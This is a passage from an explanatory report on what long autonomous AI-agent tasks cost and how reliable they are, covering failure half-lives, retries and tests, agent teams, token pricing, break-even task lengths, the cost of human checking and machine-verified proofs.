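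An overall score, which also covered robustness and how well the agents judged their own success, improved only slightly over two years of releases. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on web research, although accuracy had risen a lot. The two sets of tasks are a small sample of what agents do. The researchers also used only one scaffold for each set, so better engineering might have produced steadier results.

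The agents coped well when the researchers made one in five tool calls fail or changed the format of the data, but many did worse when they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. A firm that tests an agent with its own carefully written prompts may therefore overestimate how well it will perform for customers, who might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on web research they had not clearly improved at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest had got worse. An agent that can estimate that it fails a tenth of the time, but can't identify the failures, can't direct a person to the work that needs checking. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that such an agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

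### How engineering changes the odds

Developers can improve the odds by making mistakes rarer (a lower e), by catching and fixing more of them (a higher r), or by limiting how much work a single mistake can spoil.

Training can do the first two, because reinforcement learning on long tasks also rewards attempts in which a model made a mistake and recovered. Sinha and colleagues measured how many of their lookups and additions a model could do in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, managed at most six, while R1, the version trained to reason, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These gains reflect both training and the extra computing that reasoning uses, and keeping a running total is far simpler than completing a software project.

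Tests and saved copies limit the damage from each mistake. After each part of a task, the scaffold tests the work. If the work passes, the scaffold saves a copy; otherwise, it restores the last good copy and the agent tries again. The table applies this to an agent with a half-life of 10 hours working on a 40-hour task, which is divided into 16 parts of 2.5 hours with up to three tries at each.

| Arrangement | Chance of success |
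|---|---|
| One run, no tests | 6% |
| Perfect test after each part | 94% |
| Tests that miss one failure in ten | 71% |
| Perfect tests, but 2% of parts are beyond the agent | 68% |

The improvement is very large and the extra work is modest, about 18 per cent more attempts in the second row. The lower rows show its limits. A test that misses mistakes lets them into the saved copy, where later parts build on them. Retrying doesn't help with a part the agent can never do, and the GPT-5 results suggest such parts are common. Restoring a saved copy also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

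Zhao's experiment directly measured the effect of a fresh start by giving Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, along with the correct result of step 24. Its failure rate on each block of six steps was 1.4 to 4.6 per cent, about the same as on a short task. Restarting this way requires someone or something to confirm that the midpoint result is correct.

Where no test exists to catch errors, voting can reduce them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues had a small model solve a 20-disc version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. The model proposed answers for each move, with each proposal counting as a vote, until one answer led by a set number. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a wrong answer will be the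 first to lead by three votes about once in a million moves.

Sinha and colleagues found that voting added little when each attempt covered many steps. Meyerson and colleagues held a vote after every move, before errors could accumulate, and gave the model the winning strategy in advance. Few jobs divide into a million small decisions with a known strategy. Voting also fails when a model repeatedly makes the same mistake, because the wrong answer then wins.

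External memory keeps e from rising as the record grows. The agent writes its plan and findings to a file, and the scaffold deletes old material from the record. This shortens the input and can remove earlier mistakes, both of which helped in the experiments on long chains. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that deleting old tool results improved its agents' performance on an internal search test by 29 per cent, and that adding a memory file raised the gain to 39 per cent. However, the agent can't use deleted material that it didn't save to the file.

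### What agent teams add

Dividing a task among several agents doesn't by itself lower the risk of failure. If each step has probability p of being right and every step must be right, ten agents doing ten steps each succeed with probability (p^10)^10 = p^100, the same as one agent doing all 100 steps. A team does better if each member makes fewer mistakes because it has a shorter record to read, or if a lead agent checks the parts before combining them.

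Teams of agents also add steps, because someone has to describe each part of the task, pass on what the others have learned and combine the results. A single agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without error. If ten agents share the work and the handover to each one succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 74 per cent. The team would need better accuracy or checking to match the single agent.

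Errors are less likely to build up in research, because agents can look up different things at the same time and one failed search rarely ruins the report. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90 per cent on an internal research test. The group of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents typically used about four times as many, so some of the gain may have come from using more tokens.

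In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents given the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Mistakes spread much further when agents worked separately without a coordinator to check their results. Once a single agent could do a task about 45 per cent of the time, adding more agents tended to bring little benefit or make the results worse.

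## What a long task costs when AI does it

Retries, tests and extra agents make a long task more likely to succeed, but each adds to the buyer's bill. A person costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. An agent's cost can grow faster than that, because the agent rereads more at each step and fails more often on long tasks. So far the bill has mostly been small compared with a person's wage, but researchers disagree about whether it will stay small as tasks get longer.

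### What goes into the bill

AI companies charge by the token, at different rates for different kinds. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that tokens the model writes cost the most, because it has to produce them one at a time. Tokens it reads for the first time cost less. Tokens it has read before cost the least, because the provider has kept the results in a cache.

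An agent rereads its whole record at every step. If each step adds c tokens, an agent that takes n steps rereads c · n(n − 1)/2 tokens in total, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the rereading. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens per step and gets 1,500 new ones back from its tools. At invented but plausible prices of $25 per million tokens written, $5 per million new tokens read and $0.50 per million reread, the costs are as follows:

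| | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| Reading new material | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| Rereading the record | $4.95 | $19.90 |
| Total | $6.95 | $23.90 |

Without the cache discount, rereading would cost $49.50 for the 100-step task. A scaffold can also slow the growth in cost by replacing old parts of the record with a summary. If it keeps the record under 100,000 tokens, the agent rereads at most 20 million tokens over 200 steps, which costs at most $10. The cost then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

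Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs. They had eight models attempt each of 500 software repairs four times. The repairs took over a thousand times as many tokens as answering a single coding question or chatting about code. In a closer study of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading was the largest cost at every stage, despite the discount. Sudden jumps in cost came from steps that added something new, such as opening a file or running tests.

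The same job can also cost very different amounts from one attempt to the next. The most expensive of a model's four attempts at a repair typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly between the cheapest attempt and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents often reopened and re-edited the same files.

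Customers pay for failures too, and failures tend to be expensive. Models used more tokens on the 100 repairs that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them completed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2, perhaps because models cannot reliably detect a hopeless task and stop. Customers also can't rely on an agent to estimate the cost in advance. When Bai and colleagues had the models predict their own token use, the predictions were consistently too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best).

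Many models now have a setting for how much reasoning they do, which also affects what a task costs. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked at software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, so the lowest would have been enough. The average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. About two-fifths of the increase came from input tokens, as the average run grew from about 15 model calls to 28. With reasoning turned off, however, a smaller model, GPT-5.6-luna, made four times as many calls as at its low setting and cost 4.6 times as much.

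Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after a check finds a failure. This did at least as well as always using the highest setting on every model and benchmark they tried, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. The method works only where a check can detect the failure. They also ran each agentic task just once per setting, so some of the differences between settings are due to chance.

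The price per token is therefore a poor guide to the price of a task. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that listed prices and real costs diverge. Their paper describes reasoning models with lower listed prices that end up costing more. Tools can add further charges, such as fees for a search service, a virtual machine or the chips to run an experiment.

### Ord's hourly costs for 2025 models

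In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord asked whether companies were achieving longer time horizons by spending more and more. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If the horizon and the cost per task both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the newest agents become less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable.

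METR's total spending on each model couldn't answer the question, because METR runs models until their performance stops improving, and sometimes far longer. Ord used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which plots the horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so every fixed hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1:

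log(horizon) = log(cost) − log(hourly cost)

The line that just touches a model's curve shows the model's lowest hourly cost, at a point Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. Ord also marks a saturation point, where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so a 10 per cent increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent. Ord admits that the choice of a tenth is arbitrary.

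A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour on this chart, whatever the length of the task. At the task lengths where each agent was cheapest per hour, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). They cost far more on tasks near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as the engineer. On tasks of an hour and a half, which o3 fails half the time, it cost $350 an hour, or $525 per task.

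Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend. The evidence is weakest for OpenAI's newer models, which matter most to the argument, because METR had estimated their costs from those of the older o1. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower.

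### The reply from individual runs

A reply on the forum LessWrong uses METR's records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. For each model, it compares costs on the tasks the model completed that were close in length to its 50% horizon. It divides the AI's cost, estimated from the number of tokens used, by the cost of the person's time. The newest models in the data cost roughly 3 per cent as much as people, and this ratio had not risen from one leading model to the next.

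The reply also calculates how long the horizon would be under a strict spending limit. It counts an attempt as a success only if the agent completes the task for less than a set fraction of the human cost:

P(success within the limit) = P(success) × P(cost within the limit, given success)

The affordable horizon is the task length at which this probability falls to one half. It has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, both with no limit on spending and with limits as low as 1/32 of the human cost. At Ord's rate for an engineer, 1/32 of the human cost is $3.75 for each hour the engineer would need. A tight limit rules out some models and shortens the horizons of others, but hardly slows the trend.

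The two analyses differ so much mainly because they count different things as the cost of a task. Ord's chart shows the spending limit a model needs to reach a given horizon. METR estimates that horizon from tasks of all lengths, so successes on tasks of four hours or more help raise it, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those tasks. Ord then divides this limit by a horizon of perhaps an hour and a half. GPT-5's median cost on the one-to-two-hour tasks it completed was $1.29, but by Ord's method it needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

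The reply has better data for a firm that wants to know what it would pay, because it covers more models, including newer ones, and measures what runs actually cost instead of their spending limits. Its 3 per cent figure is still rather uncertain. Agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, and METR's records give only total tokens, so the reply assumes an even split between input and output prices. Adding the failed runs raised the costs of o1 and o3 noticeably but changed little for most other models. These problems could hide a rising trend only if they got steadily worse with each new model, and there is no obvious reason they would.

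*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains why the total cost of a task can rise without making AI less competitive. A task that takes a person ten times as long usually takes an agent more steps too, so both cost more. Spending becomes unsustainable only if progress depends on raising the AI's cost as a share of the human cost, since that share can't rise far before people are cheaper. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't depend on raising that share, though its charts illustrate the argument with invented data.

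Ord's curves show that it gets very expensive to push a given model close to its limit. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026), a METR researcher, accepts this but argues that agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. On this view, spending more on an agent solves many problems cheaply and then stops helping. If so, high costs near a model's limit rarely matter, because a firm would give those tasks to a person or wait for a better model. The note offers little data for this, but its argument fits both sets of METR results.

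### Falling prices and rising bills

Ord compared models at or near their release, when they are most expensive. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in early 2025 an o3 model could score 75 per cent on a doctoral-level science exam for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

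The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by a factor of 75 a year. After two years, the decline slows to a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The benchmarks consist of exam questions and puzzles rather than long agentic tasks, and the figures measure what customers pay, which may be less than what companies spend to provide the service.

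Seven months earlier, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gave a rougher estimate that costs fall 5- to 10-fold per year. It attributes the savings to training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, training models to reason in fewer words, and better software and chips, which make each token cheaper. On a hard mathematics test, reaching about 27 per cent accuracy took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI warns that small models trained by imitation seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the savings on real work could be smaller.

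Total bills can still rise as prices fall, because customers may move on to longer tasks. Suppose AI costs 3 per cent as much as a person paid $120 an hour. A task that takes a person 27 hours then costs about $97 with AI. If horizons grow tenfold in a year and the ratio stays the same, a task at the new horizon will take a person 270 hours and cost about $970 with AI. A firm that always gives its agents the longest tasks they can manage will then pay ten times as much per task, even though the original task, at a 13-fold annual fall in price, would cost about $7.50.

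Newer models also give customers more reason to spend. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models, run mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. On several benchmarks, including cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, success rates kept rising well beyond the budgets that published tests usually allow. Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A firm with a valuable enough problem may therefore pay far more than 3 per cent of the human cost.

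### The break-even length

The cost of cheap attempts still adds up when most of them fail. In 2026, Margot Stakenborg combined Ord's half-life model with inference costs to estimate when an agent stops being cheaper than a person. A simple version needs only the half-life h, the human wage w and the AI's cost a, with w and a in dollars per hour a person would take to do the task.

One attempt at a task of length t costs a · t and succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h). If attempts are independent, the agent needs 2^(t/h) of them on average, so the expected cost of a success is

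a · t · 2^(t/h)

A person costs w · t. The length t appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves 2^(t/h) < w/a. AI is therefore cheaper for all tasks up to

t = h · log₂(w/a)

With a half-life of 10 hours, a wage of $100 and an AI cost of $5, the break-even length is about 43 hours.

| Task length | Chance of success per attempt | Expected AI cost | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 71% | $35 | $500 |
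| 10 hours | 50% | $100 | $1,000 |
| 20 hours | 25% | $400 | $2,000 |
| 30 hours | 12.5% | $1,200 | $3,000 |
| 43 hours | 5% | $4,300 | $4,300 |
| 60 hours | 1.6% | $19,200 | $6,000 |

At the break-even length, the agent succeeds only once in every w/a attempts, which here is once in 20. The saving per task is largest, at about $1,800, when the task is around 28 hours long. For longer tasks, the extra attempts cost more than the extra human time they replace.

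Cutting the AI's cost tenfold, to 50 cents an hour, raises the break-even length from 43 hours to 76, while doubling the half-life raises it to 86. A tenfold price cut always adds about 3.3 half-lives, whereas doubling the half-life doubles the break-even length. Doubling the half-life therefore has the larger effect when AI costs less than a tenth of the wage, as it does in METR's data, according to the reply to Ord. When AI costs more than that, the price cut has the larger effect. At $20 an hour, for example, a tenfold cut raises the break-even length from 23 hours to 56, while doubling the half-life raises it to 46.

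A year of price falls at Roodman's rate would raise the break-even length from 43 hours to 80. A tenfold increase in the half-life, roughly a year's growth at METR's latest rate, would raise it to about 430 hours. Stakenborg likewise concludes that the half-life matters much more than the price. Stakenborg's estimate starts with a less favourable agent, which has a half-life of five hours and costs $17.60 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person. This gives a break-even length of about 16 hours.

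### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but GPT-5 failed every run on a third of the METR tasks near its horizon. On tasks like those, retries are wasted and someone has to stop them, so the expected cost of $400 for a 20-hour task is probably too low.

Most firms would stop after an attempt or two and give the task to a person. If the firm tries the agent once and then pays a person to start again, the expected cost is

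a · t + (1 − 2^(−t/h)) · w · t

This is less than w · t whenever the agent's chance of success is greater than a/w, so the break-even length is the same as before. The savings are much smaller, though. A 20-hour task costs $1,600 on average, compared with $400 for repeated independent attempts and $2,000 for a person alone. A failed attempt may leave some useful work, which would reduce the cost of the fallback.

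Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data uses a formula in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and Ord has since accepted that formula as probably right. The break-even length becomes h · (log₂(w/a))^(1/k), which raises the 43 hours to 115 when k is 0.6. Relying on the extra hours would be unwise, because the falling risk may only reflect the mixture of easy and hard tasks that Zhao described, and retries don't help with the hard ones.

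The cost per hour of task isn't constant either. It rises with the task's length because the agent rereads the record of its earlier work, unless the scaffold trims that record. The time a task takes a person also only loosely predicts how many tokens an agent will use. In the runs that Bai and colleagues studied, about 7 per cent of the repairs that experts had expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair expected to take over an hour. The formula also leaves out the human time spent checking the work for failures.

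Retries take time as well as money. An agent that works r times as fast as a person and makes its attempts one after another will, on average, finish sooner only on tasks shorter than h · log₂(r). For an agent four times as fast with a half-life of 10 hours, that limit is 20 hours, less than half the break-even length for cost. Running the attempts in parallel avoids the wait, but the firm then pays for all of them, including those still running when one succeeds.

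On shorter tasks, speed can be worth more than the savings on wages. A repair that brings a shop's website back tonight instead of on Thursday may earn the owner far more than a programmer's fee, so the owner could sensibly use an agent that costs more than a programmer. The wage is also the wrong comparison for work that nobody would pay a person to do. If a task is worth only $20 per human hour to the firm, $20 replaces the $100 wage in the formula, and the 43 hours fall to 20.

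## How the cost of human checking decides where autonomy pays

These break-even lengths leave out the cost of having a person check whether the agent succeeded. That person's time doesn't get cheaper when chips or models improve, so checking makes up a growing share of a task's cost as AI gets cheaper.

Suppose checking costs v dollars for each hour a person would have needed for the task, and someone checks every attempt. An attempt then costs (a + v) · t, and AI is cheaper than a person for tasks up to

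t = h · log₂(w/(a + v))

The agent in the earlier example had a half-life of 10 hours and cost $5 an hour, compared with a human wage of $100 an hour. If a checker on the same wage spends 12 minutes on each hour of task, v is $20 and the break-even length falls from 43 hours to 20. Cutting the AI's cost tenfold then raises the break-even length to only 23 hours.

| Checking cost per hour of task | Break-even length with AI at $5 an hour | Break-even length with AI at 50 cents an hour |
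|---|---|---|
| None | 43 hours | 76 hours |
| $5 | 33 hours | 42 hours |
| $10 | 27 hours | 33 hours |
| $20 | 20 hours | 23 hours |
| $50 | 9 hours | 10 hours |

With checking at $20, the limit would be only about 23 hours even if the AI were free. Halving the checking cost instead would raise it to 27 hours. Checking also raises the success rate an agent needs to be worth using at all. The agent must succeed on at least (a + v)/w of its attempts, which is one in four here, up from one in 20 when checking is free.

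Checking limits the volume of work too. An agent that runs around the clock for a week, four times as fast as a person, completes tasks that would take a person 672 hours. If each of those hours takes 12 minutes to check, checking the week's work would take 134 hours, which is more than three people could do working full time.

The formula assumes that the cost of checking is proportional to the length of the task, which suits a reviewer who reads every page. But some results take about the same time to check regardless of how much work went into them. If a check costs a flat $100, the expected cost of a success is (a · t + 100) · 2^(t/h), and AI is cheaper than a person for tasks between about 70 minutes and 37 hours. Shorter tasks aren't worth handing over, because a person could finish them in about the time it takes to check the AI's work.

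### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic model around this kind of fixed cost. In the model, a firm must complete a sequence of steps and chooses whether to do each one by hand, with AI help or as part of a chain.

A step done by hand takes a known amount of a worker's time. With AI help, the worker prompts the AI, checks the output and repeats this until the output is right. If one round takes A minutes and the AI succeeds with probability q, the step takes A/q minutes on average. In a chain, the AI passes the output of each step straight to the next, and the worker prompts for and checks only the last one. A chain of n steps therefore takes

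A / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)

where A is the time for one round on the final step. Each added step makes the chain more likely to fail but adds nothing to the time for one check.

The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps as a chain, leaving the data scientist one draft to check.

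This can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose, with invented figures, that fetching the data takes 10 minutes by hand. With AI help, each attempt takes 10 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, for an average of about 11 minutes, so on its own the step should stay with the person. But if AI already does the analysis and the draft, with a 20-minute check and a 95 per cent chance of success, those two steps take about 21 minutes on average. Adding the data step under the same check raises the average to about 23 minutes, which is about two extra minutes instead of the ten needed by hand.

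Economists usually expect work to go to whoever has a comparative advantage in it, meaning whoever does it best relative to the alternatives. In this model, who does a step also depends on who does the neighbouring steps, because a person in the middle of a chain adds another point where someone has to check the work.

Another example in the paper has five easy steps and five hard ones. Each step takes 5 units of time by hand, and a round with AI takes 1 unit. AI always succeeds on the easy steps but only one time in ten on the hard ones, so the hard ones are quicker by hand. Without AI, the job takes 50 units. If easy and hard steps alternate, using AI on the easy ones cuts this to 30. If the easy steps come one after another, a single chain covers them all in one round, and the total falls to 26.

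Two jobs with the same number of steps that suit AI can gain different amounts, depending on whether those steps come one after another. A lecturer researches the topic and prepares slides and examples in one block before class, while a tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student. Peyman Shahidi, who co-wrote the paper, says in Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that one very hard step can "undermine the entire operation".

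Over a longer period, the firm can also change who does the work. In the model, a job's wage is the sum of the skills its tasks require, and its cost is that wage multiplied by the time the job takes, including time spent handing work to the next person. AI can then lower costs even when it is slower. In one example, a step takes 5 hours by hand at a skill level of 5, so it costs 25. The AI succeeds once in eight one-hour rounds, but managing it requires a skill level of only 1, so the cost is 8. AI can also make it worthwhile to merge two specialised jobs, if the steps become similar enough for one worker to do both without an expensive hand-over.

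### Where to put the checks

An invented example shows when a chain is worth its higher risk of failure. A task has five steps, and AI is equally accurate on each. Checking one step takes 15 minutes, and checking the whole result takes 25. The middle column shows a compromise, with one check after the second step and another at the end. The assumption there is that each extra step a check covers adds 2.5 minutes, which is consistent with the 15 and 25 minutes.

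| Accuracy per step | Check every step | Check after steps 2 and 5 | Check only the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79 minutes | 43 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 80% | 94 minutes | 66 minutes | 76 minutes |
| 70% | 107 minutes | 94 minutes | 149 minutes |

The figures are average checking time per success. At 70 per cent accuracy, all five steps go right in only one attempt in six, so the reviewer keeps reading failed work. Checking only the end beats checking every step once the accuracy p satisfies

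p⁴ > 25/75

which happens at about 76 per cent. Around that point, though, the compromise is better than either. A firm that goes straight from approving every step to approving only the final result may be skipping the cheapest arrangement.

The switching point depends heavily on how hard the end result is to check. It would be 67 per cent with a 15-minute final check, but 95 per cent if the reviewer had to spend an hour working out where a report's numbers came from. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI did one step or all of them. That assumption is reasonable for a finished web page, but less so for a report based on data that nobody has looked at.

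A firm with many steps can't easily compare every arrangement, because the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps. The paper gives a faster way to find the best one. Let C[k] be the least time needed for the first k steps. If step k is done by hand, the total is C[k − 1] plus the time that step takes by hand. If step k ends a chain that started after some earlier step j, the total is C[j] plus the time for that chain. C[k] is the smallest of these totals across every possible j. Calculating it for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on finds the best plan, and the number of calculations grows only with the square of the number of steps.

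### Why better AI can bring uneven gains

The success rate of a long chain is the product of its steps' success rates, so a long chain is almost useless with mediocre AI and improves very quickly once the AI is good. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with two steps. The first is hard for AI and needs a highly skilled worker for a short time. The second is easy for AI but takes a less skilled worker a long time. AI quality, α, is the chance that the AI gets the easy step right, and the chance that it gets the hard step right is α⁶.

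| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Both steps by hand | 18 |
| 0.25 to 0.77 | AI help on the easy step | 10 + 2/α |
| Above 0.77 | Both steps in one chain | 2/α⁷ |

Improving the AI from α = 0.25 to 0.77 saves about 5.5 units, while going from 0.77 to 0.9 saves more than 8. Demirer and colleagues write that the returns to better AI can be "non-monotone". Just above 0.25, raising α by 0.01 saves about 0.3 units. The saving shrinks to 0.03 just below 0.77, jumps to about 1.1 just above it, and then declines again.

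A firm in the middle range might reasonably conclude that newer models aren't worth buying, shortly before the release of one that changes how it should organise the work. A real firm can't use this example to find its own threshold, because the costs are made up. A job with many steps would probably have several thresholds.

### What data on occupations show

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which tasks AI does and where they come in the working day. They took about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. They added people's ratings of which tasks AI could do in half the time or less, and Anthropic's data on which tasks people bring to Claude. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order workers do them, so they had GPT-5-mini arrange them.

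They first looked for runs of neighbouring tasks that people do with AI. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, and the average occupation had 2.1 runs. They then shuffled the order of tasks within each occupation 1,000 times, and separately shuffled the AI labels across the whole data set 1,000 times. The real runs were noticeably longer than the runs in either shuffled set.

Next they compared occupations with equal shares of tasks suited to AI. History teachers, sales engineers and supervisors of firefighters each have 25 tasks, of which 32 per cent suit AI, but those tasks are more scattered in some of these occupations than in others. Across all occupations, AI was used less where the suitable tasks were more scattered. This result held when the researchers also counted tasks for which AI needs extra software. When they used a narrower definition of suitable tasks, which covered only 14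 per cent of all tasks, they found no clear effect.

In a comparison of 10,708 tasks that belong to activities found in more than one occupation, a task was about 12 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did. After adjusting for the type of occupation or activity, the gap was 4 to 6 points, and whether tasks two places away involved AI made no difference.

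These results fit the model, but they are weak evidence that people are skipping checks, and the paper makes no causal claim. The researchers counted a task as done by AI whether or not a person stayed involved, so someone may have checked every task in a run. Since a run can't be shorter than one task, an average of 1.45 means that at least 55 per cent of the runs were single tasks. Longer runs may also occur because neighbouring tasks resemble each other, as drafting and editing do.

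The data also cover only Claude, and the researchers counted as manual about a third of the tasks people brought to it, because Anthropic had withheld the details. The order of the tasks is partly guesswork. When GPT-5-mini ordered them using ten other prompts, the results had an average agreement of 0.6 with the main ordering, where 1 is perfect, though the main findings held with all ten. Anthropic published its data in 2025, when agents could handle only much shorter tasks than they can now, and Demirer and colleagues expect longer chains as AI improves.

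### The argument that checking falls behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same concern to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so AI will do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Their model has a formula for each cost:

cost to automate = task complexity / (compute × knowledge)

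cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

The cost of automating a task falls as compute and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on how soon a mistake comes to light, which might take milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it.

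Hiring a more experienced expert doesn't always lower the cost of checking, because pay can rise faster than speed. An expert who checks twice as fast but earns three times as much per hour costs 1.5 times as much per check. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the most advanced work to be especially expensive to verify.

A firm can safely hand a task to AI when automating it costs less than a worker's wage and verifying it costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues worry about tasks that meet only the first condition, because they expect many firms to automate them anyway, particularly where the firm wouldn't have to pay for the mistakes. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* summarises their explanation of early adoption, that people first used AI for things they could check quickly, such as summaries, images and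 code.

The supply of experts could also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. Experts' corrections also become training data for the systems that replace them. Neither effect has to be permanent. The paper suggests AI could give beginners realistic practice, and a fall in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of experienced reviewers.

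MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes checking time as "fixed by biology". That is stronger than the model, in which monitoring tools and training can make checking cheaper. The claim also depends on what counts as checking. In the model, a check routine enough for software to run, such as a unit test (a small program that tests another program), counts as part of doing the work, so the verification left over is slow and human by definition. We can't work out from the model how much work will still need it, and the paper doesn't measure this.

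### Work that machines can check

Mathematics used to fit the argument quite well. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026). He had submitted a version in 1993 that turned out to contain an error.

Dozens of agents turned a 129-page proof into 13 million lines of Lean code in 11 days. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, notes that people had expected the work to take years. Reading the code at one line per second would take about 3,600 hours, but nobody has to read it, because Lean checks every step.

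People still have to check that the agents proved the right theorem, which was fairly easy in this case. 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic used a separate program to compare the final statement with the version of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The two matched, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who was already formalizing a more modern proof, explains which published argument the agents followed. This explanation helps readers understand the proof, but they don't need it to know that the proof is correct.

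OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours finding their Navier–Stokes proof, and formalizing and verifying it added only about a fifth to that time. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the proof concerns fluids under a smooth outside force. The proof checker Lean can confirm that theorem, but a physicist who cares about fluids with no outside force has to read the statement carefully enough to notice the condition.

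AI has also made some software much less work to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. That proof covered much more of the program's behaviour, so comparing the two projects doesn't show how fast verification has improved, but few library maintainers could have paid for even a small part of such an effort.

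Each proof covers only the property someone chose. In one library for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that no input up to a set size can make the single-threaded test programs crash with a memory error. They don't show that the library does what its users want, or how it behaves with larger inputs. A person has to read the property and decide whether it is enough, which is usually much quicker than reading the code.

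Catalini and colleagues can account for these cases, since they list mathematical proofs among the things that are easy to verify. The software project is harder to reconcile with the view that checking always lags. The same AI lowers the cost of producing both code and proofs about it, so some work that needed an expensive reviewer in 2025 no longer does. For that work, v in the break-even formula falls close to zero and the limit returns to 43 hours. The firm can also run thousands of attempts without hiring anyone to look at the failures.

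### Work that has no such test

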